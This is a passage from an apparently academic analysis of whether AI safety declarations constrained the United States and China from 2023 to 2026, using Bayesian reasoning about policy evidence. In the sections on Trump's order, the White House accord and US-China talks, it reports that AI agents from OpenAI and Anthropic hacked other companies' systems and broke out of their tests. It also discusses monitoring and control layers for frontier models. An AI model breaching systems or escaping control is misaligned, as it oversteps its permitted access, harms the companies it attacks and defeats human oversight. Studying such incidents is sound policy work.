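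Analysts can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the ministry's annual report repeats the justification that officials gave in their speeches. Civil servants usually copy ministers' speeches into annual reports whether or not the declaration matters, so the report adds almost nothing to the speeches. Multiplying by 6 again would wrongly raise the probability in the example from 0.71 to 0.94. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to ask how likely each new piece of evidence is, given the evidence already counted. An opposition politician who quotes the text in parliament and the newspaper that reports her speech count as one sign, and a second politician who found the contradiction independently may be another.

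A policy that follows a declaration may have begun before it. For example, a finance ministry may have funded a safety institute before the summit. The researcher should look for the earliest record of the decision, such as a budget line, a party manifesto or a request for legal advice. She should compare its date with the date negotiations over the declaration began, not the date of signing, because a government may prepare for a promise while still drafting it.

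Officials' explanations need similar care. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "the minister stated that the declaration guided us" and not as "the declaration guided them". The analyst then compares how likely the minister was to say this if the declaration had guided the government and if it had not. A minister who hosted the summit would probably credit its declaration either way, so her statement is weak evidence. The same statement from a minister who had campaigned against the declaration would be much stronger evidence, because she gains little by crediting it.

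If nobody accuses a government of breaking its word, the government may have complied, or critics may have missed the breach or forgotten the text. The exercises for Collier's article include "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story in which a guard dog's failure to bark shows that it knew the intruder. Holmes could draw that conclusion only because the dog would have barked at a stranger. Similarly, the absence of criticism is informative only where journalists and opposition parties follow AI policy closely enough to have noticed a breach.

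The same caution applies to a researcher who finds nothing. In the worked example, finding no citations of the text lowered the probability that the declaration binds from 0.29 to 0.15, because she could expect to find any that officials had made. If the relevant records are closed and she would find existing citations only one time in ten, her chance of finding them is 0.06 if the declaration binds and 0.01 if it does not. Finding none then lowers the probability only to 0.28.

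## The United States, 2023 to 2026

American officials signed the Bletchley declaration and both Seoul texts, refused to sign in Paris and signed again in New Delhi. American companies build most of the leading models, so declarations that don't change US policy will do little to restrain frontier AI. The United States also changed presidents in January 2025, so researchers can see what became of its commitments after the people who made them left office.

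### Plans that predate Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley declaration, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. In July, seven companies had promised the White House that outside experts would help test their models before release. Most of the American programme was therefore under way before any government signed the Bletchley declaration.

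The summit could still have influenced Biden's order, because Britain had announced the summit in June and American officials drafted the order while preparing for it. The US AI Safety Institute is the most likely example of the summit's influence. NBC News, in *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, dated the institute's creation to November 2023. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it in London in the week of the summit, days after Britain had announced an institute with the same name. But Biden's order had already required the government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to write guidelines for testing models, so some office would have had to do that work even without the summit. The summit probably led officials to choose that name and set the deadline.

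Harris also kept some distance from the summit's emphasis on future catastrophe. The White House's collection of press coverage of her speech, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, includes a New York Times headline in which she described existential harm as a present problem.

In August 2024, three months after Seoul, the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as MeriTalk reported. NIST would get access to major new models before and after their release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the public would not see the results and other leading developers had not joined. These agreements extended what companies had promised in 2023, so they are weak evidence of Seoul's influence. The declarations had more influence on a meeting that the United States hosted in San Francisco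 that November, the first of an international network of safety institutes that leaders had backed at Seoul. The network would not have existed without the summits, but hosting the meeting required little of the United States.

### Repeal and refusal

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Nobody could have shown that this broke a promise made at Bletchley or Seoul, because neither declaration committed a government to keep any particular law or order. His party had promised voters in 2024 that he would repeal the order, so any audience cost would have come from leaving it in place.

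Three weeks later, Vice-President JD Vance told the other delegations at the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", which he said had been the title of a conference a couple of years before (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI and protecting workers. They did not include the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by the previous day. Vance refused to sign the summit's statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters.

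Vance felt some need to answer the earlier summits. He brought up Bletchley unprompted and said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) quoted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. A government under real pressure from a declaration would normally argue that its new policy still served the declaration's aims. Vance instead argued that the aims were wrong, or at least in the wrong order of priority.

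In the United States, some commentators cited the earlier summits to praise Vance for departing from them. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, recalled that the British and Korean meetings had concentrated on safety and called Vance's change of emphasis correct and much needed. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* was just as favourable. A business lobby and a free-market think tank would probably have welcomed the speech whatever Biden had signed, and they don't speak for voters. But an audience cost needs somebody at home who is willing to impose it, and these two organisations, which follow AI policy closely, praised Vance instead.

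### The administration's case against safety language

Kratsios gave the fullest version of the administration's argument in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He said that a policy focused on safety and speculative risks entrenches incumbents, inhibits competition and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought could have provided abundance but went unused for decades. He added that officials who centralise control in the name of safety increase the danger that someone will use AI for tyranny. Vance had earlier added rivalry to the argument in Paris, where he warned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI (Stancy, 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*). On this view, a country that holds its own companies back loses ground to China.

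The point about incumbents is serious. A test that costs the same for every model is a small expense for Google and might be ruinous for a start-up. Governments can reduce the problem by limiting tests to the most capable models, as Biden limited his reporting rule, but they then have to decide where to set the threshold. Voluntary agreements also favor incumbents, because the largest companies negotiate with the government and shape the standards.

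The argument about China is stronger against promises to slow down than against testing. A month of tests before release gives up much less of a lead than a pause would, and the administration accepted a month of testing in 2026. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped create the fear of nuclear power that Kratsios regretted, so an AI industry that wants to avoid similar fear has reason to prevent accidents. Kratsios came close to making this point when he said that policy frameworks safeguarding the public interest are necessary to earn people's trust in AI.

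### What survived of the institute

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, a strategy for winning the AI race through innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. The plan also gave CAISI a role in evaluating frontier models.

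CAISI expanded its testing in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the government had by then renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators could see what the underlying model could do.

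The best evidence that the declarations constrained the United States is that a president who rejected his predecessor's AI policy kept and enlarged the testing his predecessor had endorsed abroad. But security agencies may have wanted the testing anyway. The two explanations predict that different parts of the institute's work would have lasted.

| Part of the work | Before January 2025 | Afterwards | Who wanted it, declarations aside |
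|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons | Central | Central, partly in classified settings | Security agencies |
| Early access to companies' models | Anthropic and OpenAI | Also Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Security agencies, the companies |
| Risk of models evading human oversight | One of two severe risks that ministers named at Seoul | Missing from Lutnick's list of priority risks | Mainly researchers |
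| Public findings | Some reports | None by August 2026 | Researchers, members of Congress |
| Work with other countries | Host of the network of safety institutes | A mandate to guard against foreign regulation of American technology | Other signatories |

If the declarations had been constraining the government, they should have made the most difference in the lower rows, where nobody powerful in Washington had another reason to continue the work. That work shrank or disappeared. A security official would have chosen to keep the work in the top two rows. Lutnick told CAISI to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies, and a taskforce of experts from across government gives it regular feedback on national security.

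The institute also had supporters outside the security agencies. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group, MacKenzie credited the institute's survival to lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Companies benefit from having one federal office that understands their models, so they too had a reason to support it that was unrelated to the Bletchley Declaration.

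If security agencies or companies wanted the testing anyway, its survival is weaker evidence that the declarations constrained the government. To estimate how much weaker, we use the method from the previous section and again start with a probability of 0.2 that the declarations constrained the government. We assume that the testing had a 0.8 chance of surviving if they did. If they did not, we assume a 0.7 chance that agencies or companies wanted the testing, and that it had a 0.85 chance of surviving with their support and a 0.3 chance without it. Its overall chance of surviving without the declarations' influence is then 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.69. Its survival therefore raises the probability that the declarations constrained the government only from 0.20 to 0.23. If nobody else had wanted the testing, its survival would have raised that probability to 0.40.

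Officials' explanations lower the estimate again. Lutnick, NIST and Trump (in his 2026 order on frontier models) all justified the testing without mentioning an international declaration. This silence is only weak evidence that the declarations didn't matter, because Trump's appointees would have been reluctant to credit something Biden had signed. If the chance of silence was 0.7 when the declarations mattered and 0.95 when they didn't, the probability that they mattered falls to 0.18, roughly where it started. All these numbers are illustrative, and the result depends most on how strongly one thinks the security agencies wanted the tests.

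The centre has not done well, even though the testing continued. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. One director had lasted days and the next a few months. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings. Their questions were the nearest thing to a domestic penalty in this period, but they concerned the centre's silence rather than anything the United States had signed abroad.

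### The United Nations and New Delhi

On 24 September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also called the worry about existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and said other countries should adopt American technology. That year the American delegation also told the UN's disarmament committee that attempts to control AI through global bodies were counterproductive. The Stimson Center noted a change in tone from earlier American statements.

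Entrapment needs other governments to object at a moment like this, and several Bletchley signatories were present at the public Security Council meeting. According to the United Nations transcript, South Korea's president listed the Seoul Declaration among his country's contributions, and the Greek prime minister credited the Paris summit and the American declaration on military AI with helping to develop norms. Both leaders cited these as achievements, and neither confronted Washington with them. David Lammy, speaking for Britain, talked about its AI Security Institute and the international scientific report on AI safety but did not mention the Bletchley Declaration, which came from a summit Britain had hosted. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might stand outside any future global agreement on AI disasters, but that is a worry about American safety rather than a complaint about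 a broken promise.

Five months later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, although Kratsios repeated his rejection of global governance at the summit. Brookings noted that China and the rest of the G7 also endorsed it. Kratsios had also told the delegates that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". If all such efforts are one or the other, he presumably regarded the declaration his government endorsed as symbolic. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the trip as a success for American exports and for AI sovereignty.

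The same administration refused to sign the Paris text and signed the New Delhi one about a year later, so the change of president can't explain the difference. The wording can explain much of it. The Paris endorsers reaffirmed a UN dialogue on AI governance, and Kratsios still complained in New Delhi that this dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". The New Delhi endorsers recognised voluntary measures led by industry, which was already American policy. The United States also wanted to sell AI to India and signed a second, bilateral declaration there, so it may have signed the first partly out of courtesy to its host. Under either explanation, the signature is evidence of what the United States already meant to do.

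### Federal scrutiny returns

In 2026 the administration moved towards the kind of oversight it had criticised. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, to lead a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. Models above a threshold would count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Under a separate clause, the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

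The scheme is voluntary, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the review periods and the list of trusted partners could become expectations that developers feel bound to meet. The administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, the Congressional Research Service noted in July. A government gives something up when it makes a leading American company withdraw a product, so this act would be strong evidence of the declarations' influence if nothing else explained it.

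Lewis Brisbois (2026), another law firm, named the appearance of new frontier models as the catalyst for the order. Administration officials then disagreed about how far it should go. They considered compulsory reviews and dropped the idea, according to the Miami Herald. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reported that Trump pulled a draft in May, partly because he thought the review period too long. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) described that draft as nearly identical to the version he signed. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days for review, and A&O Shearman read the cut to 30 as a compromise between officials who cared most about national security and those who opposed regulation. Both sides were inside the American government, and the published accounts of their dispute concern hacking,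 delay and the burden on companies.

The order's content also draws little from the summits. Ministers at Seoul had discussed capability thresholds, but Trump applied the idea only to hacking, which was not one of the two severe risks they had named, and he told the NSA to set the threshold in secret. The Congressional Research Service found a closer precedent in Biden's rescinded order, which contained some similar tasks.

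OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack can't have caused the order that Trump signed in June. Fear of what the models could do had already led the government to act before the public learned of that summer's break-ins. The attack also doesn't explain the voluntary testing framework, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) placed "weeks after rogue agents breached companies". Trump's order had given officials 60 days to design the framework, and they announced on 3 August that they had finished. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models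 remains hidden* (2026).

### The White House accord

The break-ins are a much better explanation for what happened in September. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord is a single page and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

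Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should do the same. A committee of the company's board should receive the reports and see that managers fix the problems. The signatories will meet to agree on standards, which governments might later write into law.

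Under the scoring used for the summit texts, the accord is fairly precise about who inside a company should do what. It has no common test and no government-appointed auditor, so the companies delegated little authority to anyone they don't choose. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were already promoting independent evaluators, so some signatories were promising what they already meant to do.

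Under the accord, companies are to make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, noted that two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The provision was probably a response to those incidents, since few people drafting a general statement on AI safety a year earlier would have thought to include it. The Associated Press also tied the accord to reports of systems escaping their makers' control, and said that Trump changed several policies after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the technology.

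The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is the only declaration that might plausibly have influenced the accord. It asked for independent evaluation eight days before the accord, whose third layer is a voluntary version of the same thing. Trump might have wanted an American answer to a proposal he had just denounced at the UN. If so, the call moved him towards part of what it asked for even though he rejected the institution it proposed, which would be a modest success. But the call and the accord both responded to the same break-ins, and the companies had their own reasons to offer outside audits before Congress required them. The call's influence would be easier to believe if an official had privately told the companies that signing would help Washington resist a global regulator.

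## China and its understandings with the United States

American officials who argue against restraining AI companies usually cite China, so it matters whether declarations have constrained the Chinese government. It endorsed the texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but neither of the two from Seoul, and since 2024 it has reached several understandings about AI with the United States. Chinese decisions are harder to trace than American ones because no opposition party can quote a declaration in parliament, and senior officials who might hold a leader to account for inconsistency would do so in private. The best evidence is therefore the order in which Chinese measures appeared and the differences between the two governments' accounts of the same meetings.

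### General texts and specific ones

China has tended to sign general texts and avoid specific ones. The declarations it endorsed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi contain almost no promises that a government could be shown to have broken. China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, which set the only deadline for work on severe risks, although one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the separate commitments for developers. On military AI, China backed the general call at The Hague in 2023 but not the more detailed texts of 2024 and 2026.

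Like the American and British refusals at Paris, these choices suggest that officials expected other governments to hold them to specific wording. Bad relations with Washington could also explain China's choices. At talks with American officials on AI in Geneva, a week before the Seoul summit, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on China's technology. China may not have wanted to join a text that close American allies had drafted. But China signed the Bletchley declaration at a summit hosted by Britain, another ally, two weeks after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The wording therefore seems the better explanation, though the evidence is only a few texts.

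### Which measures were already under way

| Date | Measure | What it did | Under way before the summits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Interim rules on generative AI | Required security assessments of public services that could influence opinion | Yes |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Set out Xi Jinping's principles for AI, two weeks before Bletchley | Yes |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Listed risks and voluntary precautions | Mostly; it built on the 2023 initiative |
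| December 2024 | AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments | 17 companies promised safety teams and testing before release | Partly |
| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Gave China a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes | Probably not |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Called for cooperation on risks and help for developing countries | Mostly; it expanded the 2023 initiative |
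| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Said more about losing control of AI | Mostly; it revised the 2024 framework |

Eleven weeks before the Bletchley summit, China was checking some AI models before release. Its interim rules required companies to assess AI services offered to the public if those services could shape opinion or mobilise people. Officials were mainly concerned with what a chatbot might say about politics, and the assessments did not test for the dangers that the Bletchley governments described. The rules did not cover models that a company used only internally, so a developer could build a model with dangerous capabilities without triggering an assessment.

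China's national committee on cybersecurity standards included misuse for biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control over AI among the risks in its 2024 framework. Ministers had named similar risks in a statement at Seoul four months earlier. If the framework's drafters borrowed from that statement, China was following part of a text it had refused to sign, which is one sign of a norm cascade. But Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed on "red lines" at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, including AI copying itself without approval and helping to make weapons. Chinese officials could have learned about these risks from the scientists without any declaration.

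The strongest sign that the summits influenced Chinese companies is the commitments they made in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, which a research institute under the industry ministry runs, persuaded Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and others to promise to attack their own models in tests to find weaknesses, and to be more open about their safety work. Much of this resembles what developers had promised at Seoul. But the Chinese companies did not promise to stop developing a model if its risks became too great, the commitment that could have constrained them most.

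China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the time of the Paris summit. Existing universities and research institutes formed it, mainly so that China would have a body to send to meetings of foreign safety institutes. China would have had little need for it without those institutes and the summits at which governments promoted them. As with the American institute, the summits probably influenced the association's name and form more than its underlying work. It could not require companies to submit models for testing, and the word "development" in its name left room for priorities other than safety.

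On 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented China's plan in Shanghai and proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. In the plan, China asked countries to share information about threats and improve risk assessment, but much of the plan concerned access, infrastructure and skills in poorer countries, as did the resolution that China had led at the UN the year before.

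The Chinese government had not previously opposed any of these steps. A general AI law, which could have made tests for severe risks compulsory, would have come closest to a reversal. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. A declaration that constrained China should have made such a law harder to drop, at least if somebody in Beijing had been willing to cite the declaration.

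### Sincere concern or diplomacy

Chinese leaders often describe AI as a risk that all countries share. They may mean it, or they may be trying to win support from other governments and discredit American export controls. Xi's 2023 initiative fits both readings. It called for developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, Beijing's usual description of American chip controls.

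The diplomatic benefits for China are clear. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, at its annual conference in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators presented this as a reason Washington wanted to talk. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance and repeated that the UN should have a central role. China has much more support at the UN than in a group of America's allies. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of guarding against risks together with "globally applicable rules and standards"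 and common prosperity.

But Chinese leaders also talk about AI risk to their own officials, who don't need winning over in the same way. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety and placed it alongside food and drug safety and disaster response. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought risks never encountered before and called for early warning and emergency response. These statements are better evidence of real concern than a summit speech, but they aren't conclusive. The party published them, and its idea of "safety" also covers threats to its own rule. An official who sincerely wants AI under human control could be thinking mainly of the information it gives Chinese citizens.

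Most of what China says would be the same whether it meant to limit itself or wanted only diplomatic credit. To tell which is true, outsiders need evidence of actions that set back China's own interests or that it takes out of foreign sight. One example would be a rule that made DeepSeek or Alibaba delay a strong model because it had failed a test for biological weapons risk. A government that wanted only diplomatic credit could get it without holding back its best companies. It would also help to know whether China applied such a rule to state laboratories and the armed forces, which foreigners rarely see.

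China's reaction to changes in American export controls would also help show why it raises AI safety. If Beijing does so mainly to argue against the controls, its interest should fade when Washington relaxes them, and it should threaten to stop cooperating when Washington tightens them. China has used talks this way before. It declined to continue a nuclear arms control dialogue after one meeting in November 2023 because it objected to American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

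A small version of this test took place in November 2026. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cited Xinhua. A government with a real concern would do that, but China also had a strong reason to keep Trump friendly. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls", and a quarrel over AI safety would not have helped. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that China's concern is sincere.

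### The nuclear sentence of 2024

The clearest statement the two governments have made about AI concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, and the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government included the nuclear point in its own account of the meeting. The leaders did not sign a joint text or agree on a way to check compliance, so the evidence for the nuclear statement is the two governments' matching accounts.

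The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match it, and China did so six months later. In September 2024, at the military AI summit in Seoul, China declined to endorse a broader version, which would have kept people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so a government could let AI interpret radar data and recommend a launch and still comply, as long as a person gave the order. China's preference for the narrower wording suggests that its officials read such texts carefully, although they may have objected more to the forum than to the wording.

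The Lima agreement was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it did not require either government to do anything it would not have done anyway. American policy already required a human in nuclear decisions. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and its top leaders are very unlikely to give a machine the authority to launch them.

A shallow promise can still be useful. A government that suspects its rival of automating nuclear launch may feel pressure to speed up its own procedures, so it gains by hearing that the rival has no such plan. Cheap talk allows this kind of information and coordination. But no outsider can inspect either country's command system, so a false assurance would sound just like a true one.

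### Beijing and Washington in 2026

Contacts on AI resumed slowly after Trump returned to office. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called the planned meeting the first of its kind under the Trump administration. Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI alongside trade shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

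At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The governments announced the results two days later. In Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese side described a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round to be held in November", and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

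The two accounts agree on what the governments would do but differ in how they describe it. Beijing described the November talks as the next round, while the American administration described them as the first. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". Since the two sides described China's position on a single term differently, a researcher should be careful about any agreement that only one of them has reported.

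The incident channel is the most testable promise in these understandings because the governments agreed to create something specific, and an outsider could eventually learn whether it exists. On the scale used for the summit texts, it would score 3 for obligation, 2 for precision, and 0 for delegation, since no third party has authority to check it. The governments did not publicly define an incident or say how quickly one must warn the other. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network, nothing published would oblige Washington to tell Beijing, and officials would have to decide whether doing so was worth the embarrassment.

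Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak. These resemble the two severe risks that ministers named at Seoul, in a statement that China did not sign and that the Trump administration inherited. The simpler explanation for the overlap is that American AI agents had broken out of their tests that summer, which would have put uncontrolled agents on any agenda. It might also mean that the Seoul list had become the normal way to describe dangerous AI.

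The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November, before leaving for China, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He was describing what he hoped to discuss, and did not claim that China had agreed to test anything.

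### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

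These two versions differ a great deal. If people must be involved in any military decision, an air defence system could not choose by itself to shoot down an incoming missile, but it could if the rule covers only the launch of a major operation. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* noted that the governments had not explained which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

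Also on 20 November, Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American public broadcaster NPR, noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

| Meeting | Subject | American account | Chinese account |
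|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November | AI dialogue, next round in November; incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Military operations | No major operation without a human, according to Bessent | Xi's reported remarks on AI do not mention military use |
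| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI in general | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | Closer coordination on safety risks; AI "always remains under human control" |

The governments' accounts matched on narrow subjects but differed on broader ones. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times, Xi spoke of guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping it under human control, but did not mention military decisions. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint written statement in Shenzhen after a separate meeting. Its main points, as reported by the Arms Control Association, concerned nuclear risks, UN reform, oil production and the International Criminal Court, and did not include AI. The press accounts of the military understanding rely on Bessent's interview and cite no written statement of it.

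Bessent may be right despite China's silence, since Xi may have agreed in conversation and preferred not to publish a limit on his own armed forces. But Bessent may also have made a general remark about human control sound more definite, because he was presenting the trip as a success. The promise would be easier to believe if the Chinese defence ministry repeated it in Chinese, because then foreigners could quote it back to the people who buy and use the weapons.

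The change in Trump's language is more surprising. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he still opposed global rules. He may have seen no contradiction, since guardrails for "the two of us" do not need a UN body. He also had domestic reasons to change his language. Technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and in that month's elections voters from both parties had shown opposition to unlimited data centre construction and his party had lost ground. These reasons could explain the change without any influence from a declaration.

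Trump also still spoke of a race. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said at the same press conference, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage. Bessent likewise insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. A promise that doesn't limit competition is easier for both sides to make, but it is weak evidence that either has given anything up to reduce the shared risk.

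### Whether the 2024 words survived

If a norm had passed from Biden's administration to Trump's, American and Chinese officials would probably have repeated or cited the Lima sentence in 2026. They did neither in their reported remarks. Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than "control". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by software is involved in the attack but hardly controls it. Bessent was also speaking about military operations in general, not nuclear weapons.

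Xi did say "human control", but he was repeating earlier Chinese statements about AI in general. His 2023 initiative contains the same phrase, and in 2021 a Chinese expert committee on AI wrote that the technology should always stay under human control. His wording is therefore no evidence that the Lima meeting influenced him.

In their joint statement in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed this sentence in 1985, and it has outlasted several changes of government in Washington. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises affirmed it in January 2022. The leaders' willingness to reuse earlier language makes the absence of the Lima sentence more noticeable, although Russia was not party to that sentence and might have objected to it. Repetition is also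 limited evidence that a declaration constrains states, since Russia invaded Ukraine weeks after the 2022 affirmation and then made nuclear threats.

The Lima promise may still have influenced Bessent's rule. Launching a nuclear weapon is a major military operation, so the rule includes the Lima promise and extends it to conventional war. A president who dislikes his predecessor's agreements might keep the substance and drop the reference, and American officials who had worked on the subject under Biden could have supplied the idea. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons might have more potential than agreements on either subject elsewhere. The talks in Lima could have made the talks in Shenzhen easier even if nobody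 in Shenzhen mentioned Lima.

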